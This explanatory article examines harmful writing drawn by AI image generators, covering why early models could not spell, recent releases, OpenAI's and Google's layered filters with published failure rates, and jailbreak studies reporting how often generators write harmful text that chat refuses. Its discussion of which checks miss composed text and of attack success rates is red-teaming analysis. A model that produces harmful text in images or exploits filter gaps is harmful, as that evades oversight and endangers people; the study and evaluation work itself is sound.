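# Harmful written content in AI-generated images

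## What is harmful writing in a generated image, and what made it possible?

An image generator is an AI system that turns a written description into a picture. For years these systems could draw almost anything except words, and the text on a shop sign or book cover came out as letter-like scribble. Current generators can draw readable paragraphs, posters, handwritten notes and labelled diagrams. This creates a new problem for AI companies, which train their chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for weapons instructions or a threatening letter. A refusal in chat achieves little if the image generator offered alongside it will draw the same text.

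*Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for the image generator inside the GPT-4o model, includes a harmless picture that looks like a phone photo of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard in a room with a view of the Bay Bridge. Her slightly messy handwriting lists the pros and cons of building one model for text, pixels and sound. If the handwriting were a threat instead, the rest of the picture could stay the same, and software that checked only the scene would have no basis for flagging it.

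*Rendered text* means words that an image generator draws as part of a picture. It is *harmful* when its meaning breaks the provider's content policy, whatever the rest of the picture shows. Policies differ between companies and change over time, so one service may allow a poster that another prohibits, and figures from different studies rarely measure exactly the same thing.

### Depicted, copied and composed

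Most research on misuse of image generators has dealt with harmful depictions, such as gore or sexual images of real people. These pictures need no words to be harmful, and viewers can see what is wrong at a glance.

With *copied* text, the user types the harmful words into the request and the generator draws them, for example as a slogan on a placard. The whiteboard photo was made this way too, from a prompt that spelled out every line of the handwriting. The user learns nothing new, but the words now look like a printed notice or somebody's handwriting, which matters a good deal for fraud and harassment and hardly at all for technical instructions. Because the words are in the request, an input filter, a check that runs before the generator starts, has a chance to find them.

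With *composed* text, the user asks for a kind of document and the generator works out what it should say. OpenAI's launch post also has a harmless example of this, a prompt for a Brooklyn street pole covered in parking signs. The prompt gives the gist of three joke signs about brooms, magic carpets and reindeer for the model to paraphrase. For the other signs it gives only topics, such as street sweeping and towing, so the model had to supply the wording. When composed text is harmful, the user can learn something new from it, and the request may contain none of the words that appear in the picture. Catching it then depends more on an output filter, which checks the finished image before the user sees it.

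Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, published in April, give the composed case a formal definition. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid, and they call this kind an "inscriptive" jailbreak, in contrast to the older "depictive" kind. Let *r* be the harmful request, *p* the prompt that the user actually sends, and *F* the generator, so that *F(p)* is the picture. Let *T* be any way of getting the words out of a picture, whether software or a person reading it. The attempt reaches its goal when

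*T(F(p)) ~ r*

The text extracted from the image must convey the harmful message requested in *r*. To meet the attacker's full objective, the prompt and image must also get past any checks the system runs.

Two features of this definition affect how to read reported numbers. First, Ying and colleagues require that the generator write the harmful text itself, which excludes copying. Their term therefore covers only part of harmful rendered text, and a success rate for one doesn't carry over to the other. Second, the formula uses "~" without setting a threshold for how much of the request the text has to satisfy, so in practice somebody has to judge whether a vague paragraph on the right subject counts.

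The categories also overlap, since text meant to be copied can end up being depicted. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that words a user supplies purely as lettering can change the rest of the picture, because the generator also processes them as part of its instructions. The definition above covers only the words, so it misses pictures in which harmless words and a harmless scene mean something harmful together.

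Text inside images that users *upload* is a separate problem, because a person made or found the picture and the worry is what the model does after reading it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later generator, distinguishes checks on input images from checks on generated output. An edited image can contain both kinds of text. If a user uploads a photo of a café menu and asks for new prices, the new prices are rendered text because the generator drew them.

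### Why early generators could not spell

The best-known image generators of 2022 were mostly diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture appears. The prompt reaches the model through a text encoder, a language model that turns words into lists of numbers.

Before the encoder processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with an ID number. A common word is usually a single piece, while a rare word is split into several. The encoder may therefore receive "stomach" as one number, which doesn't indicate which letters the word has or how many. It can learn some spelling indirectly, from which words appear together in its training data, but it never receives the letters themselves.

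Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested this explanation at Google Research, first by asking language models to spell words without generating images. T5-XXL, whose encoder Google used in its Imagen generator, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. The largest version of ByT5, a related model that processes text as individual bytes and so has access to the characters, spelled 98% correctly. Both figures are for models with the encoder frozen, which is how image generators of the time used them. The most persuasive evidence is that T5 did slightly worse on the most common words than on moderately common ones, where it scored up to 73%. Lack of practice can't explain this, but tokenization can, because T5 processes 87% of those very common words as single tokens, which hide their spelling.

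Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, varying only the text encoder. Each generator had to draw a sign with a given word on it, four times for each of 500 words, and only fully correct words counted. The character-aware generators beat the T5 ones by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. Liu and colleagues report that overall accuracy on the benchmark rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones.

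When prompted for irregular past tenses, the T5 generators drew the regular ending in 11% of samples, such as "fighted" for "fought". They had information about the verb's meaning and tense but lacked reliable information about its spelling. The character-aware generators never made this mistake.

Even with access to individual characters, all five generators sometimes dropped, doubled or merged letters, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the part of the system that draws the image. All five also did poorly on longer text. Generators with a purely byte-level encoder followed the rest of the prompt less well, and human raters preferred the T5-XXL version in this respect on 60% of prompts. Adding a small byte-level encoder to the ordinary one increased encoder size by less than 5%, achieved most of the spelling improvement, and narrowed the gap in prompt-following to within the margin of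 error.

### What changed

Some researchers continued to treat lettering as a special task. According to Li and colleagues, they built systems that took a mask for each character, the shape and position of each letter, or a page layout that a language model had planned beforehand. These methods worked, but a person or another program had to specify where the text should go.

More recently, general-purpose generators have become able to produce readable writing without special help. Li and colleagues credit larger models, stronger language encoders and further training after the main run, including training on human preferences. Size alone also affects spelling. In the 2022 spelling test, PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99% of English words correctly, although it too received only word pieces. Liu and colleagues thought models of that size were impractical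 for generating images, but a company that already runs a very large chat model may disagree.

Training pictures also matter, because a generator needs examples of lettering paired with descriptions that quote it. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 random images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 71 contained text, and about 60 had captions that matched the text to some degree. They also stopped cropping the training pictures to squares, because cropping cuts words in half, and that change alone helped.

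The last step was to put the generator inside a conversational model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the chat model and able to use everything the model knows. The launch post adds that OpenAI trained on images and text jointly. Futurism reported that the generator draws from left to right and top to bottom, much as a language model writes, whereas DALL-E used diffusion. The whiteboard in the launch picture shows a design combining both methods, though a diagram in a promotional image may not show the actual design.

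Outsiders can't easily tell how much each change contributed to the commercial products. Ying and colleagues credit methods that feed letter shapes to a diffusion model. Li and colleagues' broader account seems to fit GPT-4o better, since OpenAI discusses joint training and post-training in its launch post and mentions no separate lettering component.

Building image generators into chat models probably matters more for harmful text than improving their spelling. A *native image generator*, one built into a conversational model, has that model's knowledge and writing ability, so it can compose text of its own, while a generator that can only spell copies what the user typed. OpenAI now tests for this directly. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, it took question sets designed for language models, told the image generator to draw its reasoning and answer in a picture, and graded the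 written answer.

Open-weight models also have this ability, including FLUX-2-dev and Qwen-Image, which Li and colleagues also studied. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without the provider's filters.

### Releases from March 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation on 25 March 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. Gabriel Goh, who led the work, conceded that it still had trouble with very small lettering, Futurism reported. Google released Nano Banana in August and Nano Banana Pro on 20 November. According to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025), the Pro version went viral because it handled text cleanly and drew diagrams and infographics that made sense. Google built it on Gemini 3 Pro and advertised more accurate text in Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini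 3 Pro Image model*. OpenAI responded in December with GPT-Image-1.5, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes as an intermediate upgrade.

Google released Nano Banana 2 in late February 2026. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed on 21 April and improved rendered text more than the previous version had. OpenAI claimed gains in small text and dense layouts, according to launch material in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think*; one sample image shows a classroom chalkboard with a worked proof about sums of odd numbers. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* lists Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali among the improved scripts. ChatGPT Images 2.0 was also OpenAI's first image model with a "thinking" mode, which can search the web and reason about the request before drawing. A short prompt can therefore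 produce an image full of researched text that the user didn't write. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May, so studies of those two models are weak evidence about its current products.

Three releases have followed since September:

- ChatGPT Images 2.5, on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claims more complex layouts and more accurate content in pictures that include real-world information.
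- Nano Banana 2.1, in October. Google's own ratings put it at 1,048 points for infographics against 961 for Nano Banana 2, as Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports. These are Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess; if Google uses the usual version, the new model would win about 62 of 100 direct comparisons.
- ChatGPT Images 2.6, on 4 November. The main additions are speed, animated GIFs and finer control over edits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which also puts use at 4 billion images a week.

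Nearly all the quality claims in this list come from the companies that sell the models. Their admissions of weakness are probably more reliable. According to Clubic, Google concedes that Nano Banana 2.1 still draws small characters and long paragraphs badly. OpenAI said at the launch of Images 2.0 that highly detailed diagrams may need checking. Measurements are needed to show whether long harmful texts come out accurate enough to use.

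### How researchers read and score the pictures

A study of rendered text may involve thousands of pictures, too many for people to read, so researchers use *optical character recognition* (OCR), software that turns the words in an image into machine-readable text. If a picture shows a sign with the word "OPEN", OCR returns those four letters but does not interpret their meaning.

OCR sometimes fails to read words that a person can. When Liu and colleagues checked 128 of their pictures by hand, every word that OCR had marked as correct was correct. But 34% of the words it had marked as misspelled in the largest byte-level generator's pictures were spelled correctly. Those pictures were only 64 pixels on a side, so OCR should do better on today's much larger ones.

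A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it the same sign and ask whether the shop is open. Companies use such models to check finished images, and researchers use them as *judge models*, which decide whether an output counts as harmful. A single judgement can be wrong by chance, so for Images 2.0 OpenAI collected ten judgements per image and took the consensus. This reduces random error but does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, such as misreading cramped handwriting.

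Four rates turn these judgements into numbers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attempt as successful | 30 successes from 100 requests: 30% |
| Bypass rate | Share of harmful items that a filter lets through | 5 of 100 harmful images get through: 5% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that a filter blocks | The filter blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless posters: 2% |
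| Modality gap | How often a system fulfils harmful requests as images, minus how often it does so as chat text | 40% as images, 10% as text: 30 percentage points |

OpenAI's published failure rates for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 use different denominators. In one test of Images 2.0, OpenAI used prompts meant to provoke violations and got 3,112 images, of which the judge marked 685 as breaking the rules. The checks on prompts and images together missed 27 of those 685, which is a bypass rate of 3.9%, but only 0.9% of all the images. The OpenAI card for Images 2.5 divides by all test prompts, and reports that 1.09% of them for one version of the model and 1.41% for the other ended with an unsafe picture on the user's screen. Most of the difference between 3.9% and 1.09% comes from the change in denominator. Measured the newer way, Images 2.0 scores 1.64%, and the differences between the models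 are not statistically significant. All these figures also combine violence, sexual content and other categories, so none is a rate for rendered text.

Attack success rates depend on how many tries a study allows. If a single try works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries give at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two studies of the same generator can therefore correctly report either 10% or 65%, depending on the number of tries.

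At 4 billion images a week, nearly all of them presumably harmless, a filter with even a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block around 40 million every week. A company can always lower its bypass rate by blocking more images, so it is hard to judge a filter by its bypass rate without also knowing its false positive rate.

The modality gap is the hardest of the four to measure fairly. The image request and the chat request have to ask for the same thing, and the judge has to apply the same standard to both. A half-legible list of steps in a picture is hard to compare with a clean paragraph in chat, and a judge that is lenient about smudged letters will find a bigger gap than a strict one.

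## What checks does a request pass before the picture is shown?

If a ChatGPT user asks for a picture of a printed notice that threatens a neighbour, the chat model can refuse. If it doesn't, a filter can block the request before it reaches the generator, the generator can draw something milder than the user wanted, and another filter can withhold the finished picture. OpenAI describes this sequence in its system cards and has changed parts of it since March 2025.

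### From the prompt to the screen

In ChatGPT, a chat model reads the user's message and calls the image generator as a tool if the message asks for a picture. In its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI calls the chat model a first line of defence, because its safety training can lead it to decline the request before it calls the generator.

If the chat model does make the call, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here allowed and prohibited. If one flags the prompt, the generator does not run.

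In April 2026, with Images 2.0, OpenAI described a single "safety reasoning model", a vision-language model trained to reason about content policies. It checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and then the finished picture. OpenAI described a similar monitor for GPT-4o, but only for finished pictures.

Another check comes before the request reaches the image system. For Images 2.0, this check used safety classifiers. By September, for Images 2.5, OpenAI described it as a set of policy checks run by a language model. The Images 2.5 card also mentions analyzing the prompt and the uploaded image together to find malicious edits. That seems sensible for forgery, since nobody can judge a request to change the date on a document without looking at the document.

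The generator's training also affects how it handles harmful requests. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn a harmful request into a safe picture where it can. On the same adversarial prompts, 6.7% of thinking mode's pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% of standard mode's. *A Safety Report*, an independent evaluation, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies risky prompts to produce safer pictures, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking and tends to draw highly toxic images when a prompt gets past its filters. In its tests on the T2ISafety benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 4.5 had 40%, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

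The last filter checks the finished picture. Composed text may not exist until then, but if the chat model drafts the words and includes them in its prompt to the generator, the input check can find them earlier. The cards don't report how often this happens.

Some measures apply only after the user has the picture. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated and human review of conversations, and it suspends some accounts where it finds a pattern. It also adds provenance data and an invisible watermark to generated images. These help identify where a picture came from but don't assess what its words mean.

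### What OpenAI measured for GPT-4o

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o image generator on three sets of prompts. The first came from red teaming, in which vetted outsiders attacked the system by hand. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable test. The second set contained thousands more conversations, generated automatically to cover each part of OpenAI's policy. The third contained text prompts meant to reflect real-world use.

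OpenAI ran each set with the filters alone and again with chat refusals added. It reported the share of outputs that were not unsafe and the share of acceptable requests that the system did not wrongly refuse. Turned round into failure rates, the results are:

| Test set | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with chat refusals | Wrong refusals: filters only | Wrong refusals: with chat refusals |
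|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Chat refusals prevented about a third of the failures on the human attacks and a fifth on the automated ones. They also more than doubled the rate of wrong refusals on the human set. They made almost no difference to failures or wrong refusals on the real-world prompts.

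The real-world set has the highest rate of unsafe output, which is odd because the other two sets consist of deliberate attacks. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Ordinary prompts may contain more borderline cases, where the filters and the grader disagree. The 6.8% rate probably doesn't mean that one in fifteen pictures on ChatGPT broke the rules, because OpenAI chose the examples from across its safety categories.

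OpenAI also split the two red-teaming sets by subject. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, 8.6% of outputs on the human attacks were unsafe with filters alone and 4.8% with chat refusals added. For erotic content, the figures were 2.9% and 2.1%. The remaining category, "instructions for illicit activities", is the most relevant to rendered text. It covers pictures that give advice or instructions on weapons, violent wrongdoing and crimes such as theft.

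The human test for this category had only 25 examples, and OpenAI reports a score of 0.999. A single run can't produce that score, because one failure would give 0.96. OpenAI either averaged many runs or used 0.999 to stand for a perfect score. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because a system with a true failure rate of 11% would still pass all 25 examples about 5% of the time. The automated test is more useful because it had 309 examples. In that test, 2.8% of outputs were unsafe with filters alone and 2.3% with chat refusals.

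### Which layer catches what in Images 2.0

For Images 2.0, OpenAI changed the design of its test. It let the generator finish every picture and recorded which of the safety checks would have stopped each one that broke policy. This makes it possible to see how much the checks overlap:

| Pictures that broke policy | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
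| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

A second check is useful only if it catches what the first one misses. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of them (69%), compared with 77% of all violating pictures. In thinking mode, the prompt check caught 46% of the pictures the image check missed and 48% of all violating pictures. The failures of the two checks are therefore close to independent across this test set as a whole, but the checks could still fail together on particular kinds of content. Composed text is an obvious candidate, because the prompt may look harmless and the image check has to read the words.

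The prompt check caught only 48% of violations in thinking mode, instead of 77%. This is probably because thinking mode turns blatant requests into safe pictures, so the fewer violations that remain come from subtler prompts. Text that the model researches in thinking mode is also missing from the prompt, which leaves the prompt check less to detect. Both effects mean that a larger share of violations must be caught by the check on the finished picture, which also did worse, at 77% instead of 87%.

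Despite these differences between the modes, thinking mode isn't more dangerous overall. It produced fewer violations to begin with, and in both modes fewer than 1% of all generated pictures would have been unsafe and undetected. OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect enough violations in thinking mode, so the 464 thinking-mode pictures come from repeated attempts at one set of requests.

In a separate test for biological risks, OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert found that in limited cases the pictures were accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI treated the model as if it had high capability in biology and wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images.

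OpenAI then built a set of 772 images in this risk category to test the safety reasoning model. According to OpenAI, recall (the share of dangerous images that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that are dangerous) were comparable to those of its filters for chat text. This is the most direct comparison between image and text filtering in any of the cards, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures for either, so outsiders can't tell whether both perform well.

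### Results by category in Images 2.5

OpenAI published results for Images 2.5 in nine policy categories. It tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The first three columns of figures below give the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture being shown. The last column gives an approximate bypass rate for Sunburst, calculated from OpenAI's results as the number of unsafe pictures shown divided by the total number shown and blocked.

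| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 | Approximate bypass rate, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% | 1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 4% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 5% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% | 4% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% | 6% |
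| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% | 22% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% | 6% |

The wrongdoing category has the highest rate of unsafe pictures for both new versions. Roughly a fifth of Sunburst's violations in this category got through, compared with about 5% overall. The true bypass rate may be higher, because OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as a blocked unsafe picture, and some of those prompts might have led to harmless pictures.

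The wrongdoing category presumably includes instructions for crimes, but it can also include pictures of crimes and diagrams, and OpenAI doesn't break it down. The results therefore don't show whether the filters have trouble with written text. Wrongdoing may also be hard to recognise in any form. A picture of somebody mixing two liquids may or may not be a problem, while a sexual image is usually obvious.

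The samples are also small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts per category, but the percentages for wrongdoing fit 7, 8 and 6 pictures out of 245. The extremism figures fit a test with 39 prompts, which would mean the improvement from 2.56% to zero is a difference of one picture. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts.

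In April, OpenAI left cybersecurity out of its testing for Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't create and run code. In September, it included cybersecurity questions in the test that made the model draw its answers as text. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity or biology, though the company published no scores. It kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

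### The newest card

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a card for Images 2.6 that covers capabilities, evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report from the day after the launch, gives the main results. OpenAI tested its safeguards on 3,077 difficult prompts, and they failed to block an unsafe result for 1.72% of the prompts with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare.

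Both figures are more than 50% higher than the 1.09% and 1.41% recorded for Images 2.5. According to Arab48, OpenAI compared each version with its predecessor and found no statistically significant difference overall, so the increase may come from harder prompts rather than a worse model. OpenAI also stressed that the results don't measure how often unsafe pictures reach real users.

Animated GIFs are harder to check than still images because the movement or the order of the frames can break the rules even when each frame is acceptable. OpenAI added rules for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still images, but admitted that violations involving motion remain difficult to detect.

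### Has OpenAI tested the words separately?

None of OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o image generation, Images 2.0 or Images 2.5 gives a failure rate for rendered text. Arab48's account of the Images 2.6 card does not mention a test that measures this either.

The "instructions" category in the GPT-4o addendum comes closest to a separate category for written content, but it counts written steps and diagrams together. It also leaves out instructions for self-harm, which OpenAI put under violent, abusive and hateful imagery, along with extremist propaganda and gore. OpenAI separated hate from violence for Images 2.5, but the hate category would presumably include both hateful slogans and hateful caricatures with no words.

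Figures on forged documents are even harder to find, because none of the three cards has a category by that name. A fake letter or certificate might count as wrongdoing, as political content or as "other", which for Images 2.5 includes fabricated depictions of real people. OpenAI may well test for forgery internally, but the cards don't show how often its filters stop it.

The biology tests involve rendered text, and the one for Images 2.5 graded only that text. It measured whether the model can write correct answers in a picture, not whether the filters would let a user see them. The 772-image test examined the filters, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the pictures contained writing.

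A low overall rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of content. If 30 of some 3,000 test prompts asked for harmful writing and the filters missed every one, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. OpenAI could check for this fairly easily by labelling each test picture according to whether its harm lies in the words, the scene or both.

### What Google publishes

Google discloses much less about its filters. Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) for the model better known as Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) for Nano Banana 2. Neither gives a figure for how often the model produces prohibited pictures or how often a filter stops one.

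Both cards list Google's policies, which prohibit hate speech, harassment, sexual content, child abuse material, medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, and dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm. Most of these rules could apply to written words as easily as to scenes, so a poster with harmful wording would break Google's rules as well as OpenAI's. The cards also name four kinds of assessment: automated and human evaluations during development, red teaming by specialists, evaluations by people outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release.

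Google DeepMind describes the filters only as "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". It does not say whether a filter checks the prompt, the finished picture or both, or whether it reads text.

Both image cards refer to the underlying chat model's card for further safety details. For Nano Banana 2, that is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports automated safety tests covering text answers to text prompts, text answers to uploaded images, and several languages. Those results provide little evidence about the safety of pictures the image model draws.

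Google handled the most severe risks in the same way. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and found that it reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Google DeepMind concluded that the image model was unlikely to reach them either. This reasoning makes sense for what the model knows, since a smaller model probably knows less about pathogens than a larger one. But it doesn't cover the filters, which might stop a dangerous answer in chat but miss the same answer in a picture.

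Google DeepMind did publish scores for the quality of the lettering. In human comparisons, Nano Banana Pro scored 1,198 Elo points, against 1,150 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 and 997 for the original Nano Banana. Google can clearly evaluate writing in pictures at scale, but it has published nothing comparable on harmful writing. That isn't evidence that the filters are poor, but outsiders have to test the product to find out.

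### App, API and local use

The checks also depend on how somebody reaches the generator. A request made in a consumer app such as ChatGPT can go through all of the layers described above. A developer's own software can instead send requests to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface). The company still runs the generator, so it can check both the request and the picture.

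In March 2025 OpenAI said that chat refusals applied in both ChatGPT and the API, and that its scanning for child abuse material covered API customers too. OpenAI describes the safety layers for Images 2.5 as part of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, and it offers developers the Sunburst and Flare versions of Images 2.6 by name. The cards for GPT-4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give separate failure rates for the app and the API. As a rough estimate from the GPT-4o results, unsafe output on the human attacks would rise from 2.9% to 4.5% if a service had no chat model in front of the generator.

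The company also knows less about the person asking when a request comes through an API. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes to be under 18, which is easier when they have ChatGPT accounts than when they use another company's app. Suspending an account is also less targeted, because the account may belong to a developer with thousands of customers. Developers can add their own filters, and some will know their users better than the AI company does.

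Open-weight models are different because the user runs the generator. Google hasn't released this model's weights, but if it did, the effects of two safeguards on Google DeepMind's list would remain in any copy, because filtering the training data and training on human feedback both change the model. Safety filtering, also on the list, is part of the product around the model, so a copy of the weights wouldn't include it.

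When someone runs FLUX-2-dev or Qwen-Image on their own computer, the only safeguard is the resistance to harmful requests that the developers trained into the model, and further training can weaken it. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. No company checks the finished picture, and there is no account to suspend. A website that hosts the same model can add filters, so two people using Qwen-Image may face very different checks.

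## Do image generators write what chat assistants refuse to write?

Sometimes they do, even when the user doesn't disguise the request. In *TY=>0* (2026), Xie, Zeng and colleagues found that plain requests for harmful content succeeded between 0% and 34% of the time, depending on the generator. Ying and colleagues found rates of 19% to 34% for a partly different set of models. It is harder to establish how much more harmful content the same systems write in images than in chat. Xie and colleagues sent one model the same requests both ways, but they recorded only whether it refused, not what it wrote in the images.

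### A gap of 44 points

The comparison was a pilot for a July paper mainly about attacks. Xie and colleagues took 400 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts for testing language models, and sorted them into eight categories. They sent each request twice to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview, from the model family behind Google's Nano Banana 2, asking once for text and once for a picture.

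The model complied with the picture request more often in all eight categories, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Xie and colleagues concluded that safety training doesn't reliably transfer from text output to text drawn in images.

In the pilot, the same model handled both prompts, so the gap can't come from comparing a strict chatbot with a lax image generator. The pilot ran each prompt only once, but with 400 pairs, chance can't explain a difference this large. But the text came from a model built for images, and the chat assistant that most Gemini users talk to may refuse more or less often.

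### Copying a question or answering it

The prompts differed in more than the output format. The picture prompt asked for an image containing only the text that followed, and that text was the harmful request itself. If the request had instead been how to get red wine out of a shirt, a picture of those words would have done exactly what the prompt asked without explaining how to remove the stain.

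The text prompt told the model to output only text and then gave the same request. Most chat models would probably treat that as a question to answer. So a model that refuses to answer dangerous questions, but will print the questions themselves on request, would show a large gap without writing anything dangerous.

Copying a request can still do harm when the request is itself a toxic statement. AdvBench contains some toxic statements as well as requests for procedures. The more of the 400 requests asked for procedures, the less the average gap shows about harmful writing.

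Xie and colleagues also argue that a generator may expand on harmful content while drawing it. This is plausible for a native image generator, but the pilot can't show it because its scoring counted both a bare copy and a full set of instructions as compliance.

A fairer experiment would vary the task and the output format separately. Researchers would give the same model four versions of each request, asking it to copy the words or answer the question, in chat or in a picture. The compliance rates below are invented:

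| Task | In chat | In a picture | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the request | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Answer the request | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

In this example, switching from chat to pictures adds only 5 points for either task, but comparing copying in a picture with answering in chat would show a gap of 90 points. The pilot came close to making that comparison, although the model may also have treated some of the text prompts as requests to copy.

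To score the results, the researchers would have to transcribe the pictures, correct any software misreadings by hand, and mix the transcripts with the chat answers so that the judge couldn't tell which was which. The judge could then separate refusals from copies, and vague answers from harmful ones. Harmless requests of similar length would show how often the generator fails because it can't fit or spell the text. The researchers would also need to try each version several times, since a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

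### How often plain requests succeed

The main tests in both papers better show what plain requests produce, because the judges looked at the content. Xie and colleagues sent unmodified requests from two public sets, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, to four commercial generators. GPT-5 scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable the harmful content was, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Ying and colleagues tested seven generators with 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct.

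Both teams used these results as a baseline for comparison with disguised requests, which succeeded far more often. The second set in the table is StrongREJECT for Xie and colleagues and MaliciousInstruct for Ying and colleagues.

| Generator | Tested by | AdvBench | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Xie and colleagues | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 10% | 9% |
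| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Xie and colleagues | 29% | 34% |
| GPT Image 1 | Ying and colleagues | 26% | 19% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Ying and colleagues | 24% | 21% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ying and colleagues | 26% | 21% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Ying and colleagues | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen-Image | Ying and colleagues | 32% | 25% |
| Seedream 4.5 | Ying and colleagues | 34% | 28% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Ying and colleagues | 34% | 27% |

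GPT-Image-2, presumably the API version of the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0, fulfilled none of the requests. The whole-number percentages would fit 100 requests in each of the two sets. If that is right, a generator that fulfills 1.5% of such requests on average would still fulfill none of the 200 about 5% of the time.

For the other three models that Xie and colleagues tested, many requests were neither refused nor successful. GPT-5 also rated how closely each picture matched the meaning of the request, again out of 5, and Nano Banana Pro averaged 3.38 over all AdvBench requests. If refusals scored zero, as GPT-Image-2's average of 0.00 suggests, Nano Banana Pro must have returned a picture for at least 68% of requests, because even perfect scores on fewer requests would give a lower average. Yet only 12% of requests counted as successes. Seedream 5.0 Lite succeeded on 29% of requests but,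 by the same reasoning, returned a picture for at least 69%.

Most of these pictures, then, were related to the request but didn't meet the threshold for severe and usable content. Some may have shown only the words of the request. Others may have shown a scene with little or no writing, because the requests didn't ask for any. If Xie and colleagues had counted every picture as compliance here, as they did in the pilot, Nano Banana Pro's rate would have been at least 68% instead of 12%, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the 44-point gap.

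Ying and colleagues came closer to separating copying from answering by comparing the plain requests with versions that explicitly asked for a written answer in the picture. Averaged over the seven generators, the explicit versions succeeded slightly more often, at 30.9% versus 29.4% on AdvBench and 26.6% versus 23.6% on MaliciousInstruct.

The judge, GPT-4o, first transcribed the picture, then assessed whether the words matched the intent of the request and whether they were unsafe in themselves. A picture that only copied the question should not have passed as harmful text, though a lenient judge might have marked some as unsafe. Even so, these results are the best evidence that several generators will write harmful text for users who simply ask.

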